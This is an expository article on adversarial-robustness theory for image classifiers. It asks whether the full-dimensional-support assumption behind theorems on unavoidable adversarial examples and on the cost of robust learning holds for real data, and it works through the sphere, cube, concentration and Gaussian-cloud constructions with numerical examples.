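# The full-dimensional support assumption in adversarial robustness theory, and whether real data satisfy it

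## The assumption, the objection to it, and the terms needed

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in 2013. By 2018, new attacks had quickly broken most of the proposed defences, as *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts. This led several groups to ask whether the classifiers were at fault. Some of their theorems show that every classifier for a certain kind of data has adversarial examples, and others show that a robust classifier exists but needs far more data or computation to learn than an ordinary one.

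Many of those proofs assume full-dimensional support, meaning that the data vary in every direction of the input space, or in every direction but one. Critics object that real data, especially photographs, lie near sets of much lower dimension, so the theorems may be correct but have little bearing on photographs.

### Adversarial examples and robust error

The size of an alteration depends on the norm used to measure it. For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker adds 0.03 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.04 from the second. The ℓ2 norm of the change is its straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.04. If the classifier labels the original image correctly but the altered one incorrectly, the altered image is an adversarial example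 for a perturbation size ε of 0.05 in ℓ2, or 0.04 in ℓ∞.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a change to an image can differ more when the image is larger. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it has 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Shifting one coordinate by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 norm but puts a visible dot on the picture.

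The robust error of a classifier f is the share of inputs that it misclassifies outright or that have an adversarial example within ε. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, write it as a probability over inputs x with true label y:

Pr[ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and f(x + z) ≠ y ].

Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error. Some authors instead compare f(x + z) with the true label of the altered input, and under that definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers, as long as a small perturbation does not change the true label.

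The gap between the two kinds of error was large when the theorems appeared. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that the best defence of the time had less than 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of around 0.01, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95% with no attacker.

### Support, dimension and codimension

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability. If data points are drawn from a bent, infinitely thin wire in a room, each point has three coordinates, so the ambient dimension n is 3. Near any one point, the data vary only along the wire, so the intrinsic dimension k is 1 and the codimension, n − k, is 2. For a curved, infinitely thin sheet of paper, k is 2 and the codimension is 1. Support is full-dimensional when it has positive volume, so that the data vary in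 every direction. A patch of fog has full-dimensional support, but the wire and the sheet do not because they have no volume.

Ambient dimension is easy to increase without adding variation to the data. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical copies. With 2 × 2 blocks, the ambient dimension rises from 784 to 3,136, but the enlarged digits still vary in at most 784 independent directions. Photographs have a weaker form of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

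The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a smooth set (a manifold) whose dimension k is far below the input dimension n. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class of data as its own manifold and let an attacker move any point on it by up to ε. A robust classifier must then be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around each manifold, and this tube has dimension n even when the manifold does not. A tube of radius one centimetre around a metre of wire holds about 0.3 litres, while a layer extending one centimetre to either side of a square metre of paper holds about 20 litres. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power n − k, the codimension, so a tube around a manifold of high codimension has very little volume but still extends in every direction. An on-manifold perturbation moves a point along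 the manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it away from the manifold.

Low-dimensional data therefore do not by themselves make a classifier safe. What they put in doubt is whether theorems about fog apply to wires.

### Khoury's objection and the five worlds

Marc Khoury raised that doubt in a 2019 paper, revised in 2020. He objected that the data in work by Schmidt and colleagues, Bubeck and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues, and Shafahi and colleagues have support of "full or nearly full dimension". His description mostly fits the settings they used. Schmidt's group drew its data from two Gaussian clouds with equal spread in all directions, and Shafahi's used the unit cube and the surface of a sphere. The spheres have nearly full dimension. Gilmer's group, for example, used two concentric spheres of dimension 499 in a space of dimension 500, so their codimension is one.

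Khoury placed his own view within a scheme of five "worlds" that came together over three papers. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, the second below. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, set the five out as numbered worlds:

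1. No robust classifier exists, whatever one is willing to spend.
2. A robust classifier exists, but evaluating it on an input takes too much computation.
3. A robust classifier that runs efficiently exists, but learning it takes many more samples than ordinary learning does.
4. The samples suffice, but extracting the classifier from them is computationally intractable.
5. Everything is easy: running the classifier, collecting the samples and training on them. People may simply not have found the right algorithm yet.

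The worlds describe individual classification tasks, not machine learning as a whole. Constructing a task in World 4 shows that such tasks exist, but not which world classifying photographs belongs to. For images, there is at least some evidence against World 1, because people recognise them with a low error rate that small perturbations hardly affect. People also do this quickly, which counts against World 2.

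Khoury wrote that he believes practice falls in the fifth world, but he did not measure this. Degwekar and colleagues leaned the same way for a reason unrelated to dimension. They proved that any task in World 4 would yield a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography, and they would be very surprised if natural image classification yielded one. Their proof requires a single efficient attacker who defeats every efficiently learned classifier, so it does not cover tasks that are hard in a looser sense. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still described the distributional assumptions behind the theorems as largely unverified in practice.

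### Four assumptions under one name

"Full or nearly full dimension" runs together four properties, and different theorems rely on different ones.

Full-dimensional support requires only that the support have positive volume, however small. Pal and colleagues give an example with two classes in the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. One class fills a slab of thickness e^(−α), for some large α, around the plane where the first coordinate is zero. The other fills a slab of the same thickness around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. Both classes have full-dimensional support, yet some classifier has a robust error in ℓ2 of at most e^(−α)/2 + 2ε. For α = 10 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 10% in any ambient dimension. Most of the error, which appears unavoidable, comes from the region where the slabs cross.

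Requiring a bounded density is stronger than requiring full-dimensional support. The density bound U is the largest value of a class's probability density relative to the uniform density, and Shafahi and colleagues need U to be moderate for their guarantees to be informative. Since the total probability is 1, a class with bound U must occupy at least 1/U of the cube's volume, so a finite bound implies full-dimensional support. But full-dimensional support does not ensure a moderate U, because a support can have positive volume while U is extremely large. Even the slabs above, at α = 10, have a U of about 44,000.

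Isoperimetry concerns how quickly a set grows when one adds all points within ε of it, forming its ε-expansion. On a sphere of radius 1 and dimension 1,000, the inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use shows that expanding any region covering half the surface by 0.1, measured along the surface, gives a region covering more than 99.5% of it. On a sphere of dimension 10, the same formula guarantees only about 40%, less than the original half. The figure for dimension 1,000 is the same whether the sphere sits in a space of 1,001 coordinates or 150,000, and the sphere has no volume in either space. Isoperimetry therefore does not require full-dimensional support, nor does full-dimensional support guarantee isoperimetry. For example, if the data fill two separate solid balls, each with half the probability, expanding one ball by less than the gap between them adds no data.

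Independent noise in every direction is a stronger condition than full-dimensional support. The Gaussian clouds of Schmidt's group meet it, because each of the n coordinates receives its own random disturbance with the same variance. The slabs do not, because they are nearly flat in one direction and broad in all the others. The enlarged digits do not meet it either, because each disturbance is copied into four pixels, which therefore don't vary independently.

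### Why support alone cannot settle the matter

Take any distribution of data whatever, even a single image repeated for ever, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The density of the result at a point x is the average, over the original data X, of

(2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖x − X‖² / 2σ²).

This is positive at every x, however small σ is. The support of the noisy data is the entire space.

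Adding the noise changes nothing of practical importance. With σ at one millionth and n at 3,072, it moves a typical image by about 0.00006 in ℓ2, so a classifier that was right everywhere within ε of the clean image is right everywhere within ε − 0.00006 of the noisy one. One could equally argue that image data have dimension strictly zero, because digital images store each coordinate at one of 256 levels and the possible images therefore form a finite set of isolated points. The data in the hard task that Bubeck, Lee and colleagues built are also discrete, consisting of strings of zeros and ones, so Khoury's phrase does not literally fit that task.

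The density does depend on σ. Around a manifold of dimension k, the peak density grows roughly as σ to the power −(n − k) as the noise shrinks. If n were 3,072 and k were 30, a tenfold cut in the noise would multiply U by about 10^3,042. The useful questions are therefore how large U is, how thick the data are compared with ε, how fast expansions grow, and how large the noise is compared with the class separation (the smallest distance between points of different classes).

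Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the manifold objection and proposed adding noise. If the data lie on a set without volume, one can first blur each pixel by a uniform random amount of up to ε₁, which gives the set positive volume, and then look for adversarial examples of the blurred data within ε₂. They claimed only that their arguments remain relevant "at least in theory". That qualification is needed because the guarantee depends on how large U is. Blurring makes U finite, but a thin blur around a set of high codimension leaves it very large.

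### Two opposite uses of "concentration"

The word "concentration" has two meanings in this literature, with opposite implications for robustness. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reports that datasets with high concentration are inevitably non-robust. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated. Both claims are defensible because they are about different properties.

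Xiong's group means concentration of measure, the property that a small expansion of any sizeable set covers almost all the probability. The concentration function measures this by giving, for each ε, the largest share of probability that the ε-expansion of a set A can miss when A carries at least half the probability. When that share falls quickly as ε grows, nearly every point lies close to a classifier's mistakes, or to the region it assigns to other classes. Isoperimetry is a quantitative form of this property.

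Pal's group calls a distribution "concentrated" when most of its probability lies in a set of tiny volume. Formally, there is a set S with probability at least 1 − δ and volume at most C·e^(−nε), for some constant C. This is called small-volume concentration. Shafahi and colleagues also use "concentrated" in roughly this sense, for classes with a large U, although their proofs use concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues replaced Pal's word with "localized" to avoid the clash in terminology.

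Data can also have both properties at once. Data spread evenly over a 1,000-dimensional sphere in a 150,000-dimensional space occupy no volume in that space, but almost every point on the sphere is only a short distance along it from any given half.

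## Isoperimetric proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any region that covers half of it. So if a classifier assigns half of the sphere to other classes, almost every point of the remaining class is close to a point with a wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem that applies to every classifier. Other theorems from the same year start from the points that a classifier already gets wrong and assume less about the data.

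### The sphere theorem, step by step

The data lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, whose surface has dimension n − 1. V is the upper bound on a class's density, relative to the uniform density on the surface. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and one spread evenly over half of it has V = 2. The classifier gives every point of the sphere exactly one label. The proof has four steps.

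1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and call the assigned region R. With two or more classes, at least one such class exists. The points outside R all have some other label, and they cover at least half of the sphere.
2. Expand the complement of R by ε, measured along the surface. A point of the class is safe only if it lies outside this expansion, because only then does every point within ε of it have the right label.
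3. Find the smallest size the expansion can have. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers at least half of the sphere expands less than a half sphere does. An expanded half sphere misses at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface, so the safe points cover no more than this, whatever the shape of R.
4. Convert area into probability. A class with density bound V puts at most V times as much probability on a region as the uniform distribution does, so multiply the area of the safe points by V.

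For a random point of the class, the classifier therefore mislabels either the point itself or another point within ε of it, with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The sphere's dimension enters through the exponent at the third step, and the density enters as a multiplier at the fourth. The result also holds when ε is measured in ℓ2 distance, because the straight line between two points on the sphere is shorter than the path along the surface.

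### The size of the guaranteed perturbation

For a 99% guarantee with V = 1, the subtracted term must equal 0.01, so (n − 1)ε²/2 = ln 62.7 ≈ 4.14 and ε = √(8.28/(n − 1)). The unit sphere in the input space of CIFAR-10 has dimension 3,071, which gives ε ≈ 0.052. A unit sphere of dimension 26 gives ε ≈ 0.56. Two random points on either sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so the attacker needs to move a point by about 4% of that distance on the 3,071-dimensional sphere and about 40% on the 26-dimensional one. Placing the 26-dimensional sphere in a space of 3,072 coordinates doesn't change its ε.

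When V = 1, the class covers the whole sphere, but the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to it and so mislabels at least half of the class even without an attack. A perfect classifier becomes possible at V = 2, when the class fills exactly half of the sphere. The two values of ε then rise to 0.056 and 0.61.

A moderate density bound V has only a mild effect, because ε grows with the square root of log V. On the sphere of dimension 3,071, raising V from 1 to 1,000 increases ε from 0.052 to 0.085. The guarantee disappears if V grows exponentially with the dimension, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found real image classes too localised for the corresponding bound on the cube to apply.

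### The cube, and why the norm matters

Images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and in a cube no single shape has the smallest expansion for every volume and every ε. Shafahi and colleagues therefore started from Gaussian data, for which the sets that expand least are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat cut). They took n independent standard normal values and replaced each with the share of the normal distribution below it. This produces a uniform distribution on the cube and shrinks every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. A set filling half of the cube therefore fills at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of it after expanding by ε, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

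Multiplying by the density bound U, as on the sphere, leads to the published ℓ2 guarantee:

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The published exponent contains a small error. The derivation yields exp(−πε²), and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected formula. With U = 1, a 99% guarantee requires ε ≈ 0.95, while the published exponent would give 0.70.

The dimension n matters even though it does not appear in this formula, because distances inside the cube grow with n. Two random points of the cube are typically about √(n/6) apart, which is 22.6 for 3,072 coordinates and 2.1 for 26. A perturbation of 0.95 is about 4% of that distance for 3,072 coordinates and 46% for 26, close to the sphere's proportions. An attacker who spreads 0.95 evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by 0.017, or about four of the 256 brightness levels.

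The same formula holds for ℓ∞, but it is almost useless there. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.95 lets the attacker turn every black pixel nearly white. The bound can hardly be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a classifier labels images only by whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 can change every pixel by up to that amount, but only the change to the first pixel affects the label. Expanding one class's half of the cube by 0.1 therefore covers 60% of the cube, however many pixels the image has. The general bound, Φ(√(2π) · 0.1), already guarantees 59.9%.

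Assuming a large number of classes also reduces the perturbation needed. If a class is spread evenly over one thousandth of the cube and the classifier labels exactly that region correctly, the other labels cover 99.9% of the cube before any expansion. The ℓ∞ perturbation needed for a 99% guarantee then falls to about 0.47, which is still far from imperceptible.

Shafahi and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ guarantees as much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Much of the difference comes from the scale of the coordinates. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in size, so a change of 0.052 to each coordinate is nearly three times that size.

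On the cube, there is also a bound for sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. An attacker who may alter m coordinates succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−m²/n). For a class with U = 2 in 3,072 dimensions, altering 136 coordinates is enough to guarantee a success probability of at least 99%.

A weaker theorem by the same group comes closest to using full-dimensional support in its plain sense, because it requires only that the support have enough volume. If the support of a class fills at least ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, then at least one point of the class has an adversarial example within ε in ℓ2. For ε = 10, a size the group used to illustrate attacks on photographs, the required volume is about 10^−137. In 3,072 dimensions, even a cube with sides of 0.90 is too small to meet this requirement.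 The theorem does not show whether the vulnerable points are common or extremely rare.

### Errors on two concentric spheres

Adversarial examples can be common even when the classes are well separated and a perfect classifier exists. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task is to decide which sphere a point comes from. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 solves the task perfectly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 in ℓ2 can make this rule fail.

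The support has codimension one and is "nearly full" because a point can vary in 499 of the 500 independent directions, all except the one towards or away from the centre.

The group trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each for a million steps, using 50 fresh points per step, or 50 million in all. The trained network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then searched for errors by following the network's gradient from a correctly classified point, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. On the inner sphere, the average ℓ2 distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

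These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, which contradicts the idea that such examples must lie off it. The number of dimensions made a large difference. In 100 dimensions the average distance settled at about 0.7, and below 100 the search found no errors, though this does not prove that there are none.

A theorem from the same work explains why errors so rare can be so close. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

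Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. In high dimension almost all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of roughly one in 600,000. An error rate of one in ten million would allow about 0.23, so the trained network, at 0.18, was not far from the best possible arrangement. The group also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and the average distances came close to the theoretical limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure.

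The number under the square root reflects the dimension of the sphere. On a 26-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about 0.45.

The theorem does not apply at an error rate of exactly zero, which one of the networks reached when trained on unlimited fresh data. This network squared the outputs of its single hidden layer, which suits a task about distance from the centre. Trained on only a million points, the same design still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that a perfect classifier requires. The researchers also initialized the network as a perfect classifier and trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples.

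### From spheres to any concentrated distribution

These arguments use only one property of the sphere, which is that sets grow quickly in probability when they are expanded. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalizes them to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. Its theorem uses the concentration function α(b), the largest probability that can remain outside a set after it is expanded by b, among sets with probability at least 1/2.

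Let E be the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, with probability η. The proof expands E twice:

1. Choose b₁ large enough that α(b₁) is smaller than η. Suppose that the b₁-expansion of E carried at most half of the probability. The points left outside it would then carry at least half, and their own b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁), which is less than η. That expansion would have to include some point of E. But then a point supposedly more than b₁ away from every error would have an error within b₁. The supposition is false, so the b₁-expansion of E carries more than half of the probability.
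2. Expand the result by a further b₂. Since the starting set now carries more than half, the new expansion misses at most α(b₂).

So all but a fraction α(b₂) of the data lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error. On the sphere of dimension 3,071, with an error rate of 1% and a target of 99%, b₁ and b₂ are each 0.052, so ε is about 0.104. The exact isoperimetric inequality for the sphere lowers this to about 0.084. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are looser because the proof works in many spaces.

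The most useful cases are the normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces in which α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n) for constants k₁ and k₂. In these spaces, a constant error rate puts nearly all data within a distance of order 1/√n of an error. The sphere, the cube and the set of all orderings of n objects belong to such families.

Isoperimetric proofs also cover any distribution with independent coordinates, when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. With 3,072 independent coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an attacker can reach a misclassified point from 99% of inputs by changing at most 169 coordinates. The coordinates may be zeros and ones, so the data need not have volume or a density. But the result requires independence, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

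Mahloujifar and colleagues thought natural probability spaces were more likely than not to be Lévy families, but they left whether images form one to later work. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues observed that most formal results about data and robustness still rest on simple synthetic distributions.

The theorem shows that errors exist nearby, but not that an attacker can find them in reasonable time. Later work gave polynomial-time attacks for the case of independent coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends these attacks to every classifier whose error rate is at least one over some polynomial in n.

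### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, put a single number σ in place of the concentration function. He considers the data of one class, with distribution P, and lets the attacker move points along the manifold that supports the class. The condition on P compares two measures of how far it is from another distribution ν. One is the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The other is the relative entropy KL(ν‖P), which depends only on how the probabilities differ and ignores distance. P satisfies the transport inequality with constant σ if, for every ν,

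W₂(ν, P) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖P)).

To apply this to robustness, let ν be P restricted to the points of the class that the classifier gets wrong. If these points have probability η, the relative entropy of ν with respect to P is ln(1/η). One can therefore move the class onto its errors over a root-mean-square distance of at most ε₀ = σ · √(2 ln(1/η)), so the average distance from a point to the nearest error is also at most ε₀. By Dohmatob's theorem, for ε above ε₀, the share of the class that remains robust to perturbations of size ε is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). With an error rate of 1%, ε₀ is about 3.0σ, and at least 99% of the class is vulnerable to perturbations of about 6.1σ.

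A uniform distribution on the unit sphere of dimension k satisfies the inequality with σ = 1/√(k − 1). For k = 3,071, this gives a 99% figure of ε ≈ 0.11, slightly weaker than the direct calculations. A Gaussian distribution satisfies it with σ equal to the standard deviation in its widest direction. If a Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 directions, its points typically lie about 55 from their centre, and a perturbation of 6.1 is 11% of that distance. If the class varies in only 26 directions, with the same standard deviation in each, its points typically lie about 5.1 from their centre, and a perturbation of 6.1 is larger than that distance.

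Full-dimensional support is again unnecessary, because Dohmatob's result also covers images that a smooth generator produces from a few Gaussian numbers. A hundred input numbers yield a set of dimension at most 100, however many pixels the images have. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had studied this model earlier in 2018. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the images satisfy the inequality with a constant L times that of the Gaussian input. The practical difficulty is that σ has to be large when a class falls into parts separated by a wide gap, and the guaranteed perturbation is then large too.

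Dohmatob trained a convolutional network to 98% accuracy on MNIST. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack declined slowly, then collapsed beyond a threshold, which he took as a sign that MNIST might also be concentrated. This is weak evidence for a limit on all classifiers, since a poorly trained network could produce the same curve. Gilmer and colleagues had found evidence against a tight limit. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average. The hypothetical set lies beyond a hyperplane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, and a sphere has no such direction.

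### Changed predictions and error regions

These proofs commonly use two definitions of an adversarial example. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker succeeds if altering the input changes the classifier's label. Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from that altered input's true label. The theorems differ in what they require and in which kind of adversarial example they guarantee.

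| Theorem | Requirement on the data | Requirement on the classifier | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Moderate density bound on the sphere or cube | At most half of the space assigned to the class | Prediction change, for points labelled correctly |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform distribution on a sphere | Some error on the sphere | Error region |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Small concentration function | Error rate above α(b₁) | Error region, with a variant for prediction changes |
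| Dohmatob | Transport inequality with small σ | Some error on the class | Error region, along the class's manifold |

Unlike the error-region theorems, the sphere and cube theorems of Shafahi et al. also apply to a perfect classifier, but they then show only that the classes are close together. Suppose the true classes are the two halves of a sphere of dimension 3,071 and a classifier separates them perfectly at the equator. By the sphere theorem, 99% of each class lies within 0.056 of the other half. An attacker who pushes a point across the equator changes the prediction, but the new prediction is correct because the true label has changed too.

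Keeping the two classes 0.1 apart would require removing all data from a band around the equator that holds 99.4% of the surface. Each class would then occupy at most 0.28% of the sphere, and V would be at least about 360. At ε = 0.05 the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee, and the cut at the equator is robust to any perturbation smaller than 0.05. On a high-dimensional sphere, even a moderate density bound therefore implies that the classes nearly touch.

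## Constructions on the cost of learning robustly

Other theorems assume that a robust classifier exists and address how hard it is to find. Their proofs use specially constructed tasks. Khoury (2020) noted in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that the support of the data is the entire input space in two of these constructions. Only some of the proofs need the data to vary in every direction.

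### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for ordinary and for robust learning. Their main task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a signal vector θ that the learner does not know. The length of θ is √n, so a typical coordinate has size 1. An example with label y is

x = yθ + σg,

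where g consists of n independent standard normal values. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times n^(1/4), which in high dimension is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate.

A single labelled example is nevertheless enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get w = θ + σg, then classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with w, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The products of signal with signal add up to n. The products of noise with noise have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√n. For σ = c·n^(1/4), this is c²n, which is much less than n when c is small. With 3,072 coordinates, signal values of ±1 and σ = 4, the expected error is about 0.04%.

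An ℓ∞ attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by moving every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. After one example, w is mostly noise, and its coordinates have an average absolute value of about 3.3. An ε of 0.5 therefore lowers the score by about 1.6n, more than the signal's contribution of n, and the robust error is about 98%.

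Averaging N examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √N. In this case, eight examples bring the robust error down to about 1%. In general, N must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which is ε²√n at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of this order is enough for ε up to 1/4.

### Where the proof needs noise in every coordinate

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. In the proof, they drew the coordinates of θ from a standard normal distribution.

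1. After N examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, shrunk by the factor N/(N + σ²). Call this estimate m. The remaining uncertainty about θ is the same in all directions.
2. Given those examples, a new input from class +1 has a Gaussian distribution centred on m. An input from class −1 has the same spread but is centred on −m.
3. The attacker subtracts m from inputs of class +1 and adds m to inputs of class −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half of the time.
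4. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. A typical coordinate has size √(N/(N + σ²)), and the largest of n is greater by a factor of roughly √(2 ln n). At the highest noise level, the attack therefore works whenever N is below a constant times ε²√n/ln n.

The last step needs noise in every coordinate that carries signal. Suppose the first coordinate has a signal of size 1 and no noise. Its entry in m is then ±1 after one example, and an attacker with ε below 1 cannot cancel it. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is perfectly robust, and a learner can identify the coordinate from a few examples because its absolute value never changes. The data now lie on two parallel hyperplanes, so the lower bound fails even though the support is only one dimension short of full.

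Adding constant pixels to the input does not have this effect. The support then has zero volume, but the proof still works if n is replaced by the number of noisy coordinates. For this theorem, full-dimensional support is a by-product of the noise.

The lower bound describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but it is weak at the size of real images. With n = 3,072 and σ = 4, the largest coordinate of m after one example is about 0.9. The attack in the proof therefore needs an ε of about 0.9, which is close to the size of the signal. Schmidt and colleagues named two further ways around the bound. Real images may have less noise than the model assumes, and a learner may have prior information about θ, for instance from a network's architecture.

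The number of extra examples that robustness can require is also limited. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues considered a learner with unlimited computing time and a finite list of candidate classifiers. If the list contains a robust classifier for the task, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. They describe the hard case of Schmidt's group as essentially a set of 2^n possible tasks, so a number of examples proportional to n is enough. When a neural network generates each class from random numbers, the number of examples needed grows with the network's number of weights and layers, but only logarithmically with n. This result requires no assumption about the dimension of the support.

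### Black-and-white data

Schmidt and colleagues constructed a second task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite templates, and each example is its class's template with each coordinate flipped independently with probability ½ − τ. With 3,072 coordinates and τ = 0.125, a coordinate agrees with its template 62.5% of the time, and a classifier learned from one example again has an ordinary error below 0.1%.

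Here too, linear classifiers need many examples to be robust. At the noise level studied, where τ is of order n^(−1/4), they need about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand an ε comparable to τ. No linear classifier achieves a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. But a single example is enough for robust learning if the classifier first rounds every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1, because this simple nonlinear step undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1.

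This task has random variation in every coordinate, as the Gaussian one does, but its support is a finite set of points. If we add an independent uniform disturbance of at most 0.2 to each coordinate, the support has positive volume in n dimensions, but the task stays easy because rounding still removes every perturbation below 0.8. Robust learning can therefore be easy even when the support is full-dimensional and every coordinate has independent noise, provided that the noise leaves a gap between the values that matter.

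Schmidt and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on real images. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and a fixed rounding layer at the front of the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

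On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack is consistent with a shortage of data, but the experiment did not vary the intrinsic dimension, so it cannot show whether dimension caused the shortage.

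### A subspace hidden among Gaussian directions

Bubeck and colleagues studied how much computation is needed to learn from the examples, rather than how many examples are needed. In their task, two classes differ only within a hidden subspace of dimension h and are both standard Gaussian in all other directions.

Within the subspace, each class has its own one-dimensional distribution along every axis, made of narrow spikes that fall in the gaps between the other class's spikes. The positions and weights of the spikes are chosen so that each distribution matches the moments of a standard Gaussian up to order m. Neighbouring spikes of opposite classes are at least about 1/√m apart. Over h axes, this gives an ℓ2 distance of about √(h/m) between nearly all points of the two classes, so someone who knows the subspace can classify robustly. The tolerated perturbation can grow almost as fast as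 √(log n), while a typical input has length √n.

A learner that does not know the subspace has to search for it. The proof covers learners that use statistical queries, such as logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. These learners request the average of a function over each class and receive it with a small error. Because the moments match, an average gives the learner almost no information unless the function depends on directions near the hidden subspace. The number of nearly perpendicular candidate subspaces is exponential in a power of n, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them, so the learner needs exponentially many queries even if the errors are exponentially small.

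So far the task is also hard without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, the group added one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can predict the label from that coordinate, but an attacker with ε above ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the original problem. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although the group expected those to fail too.

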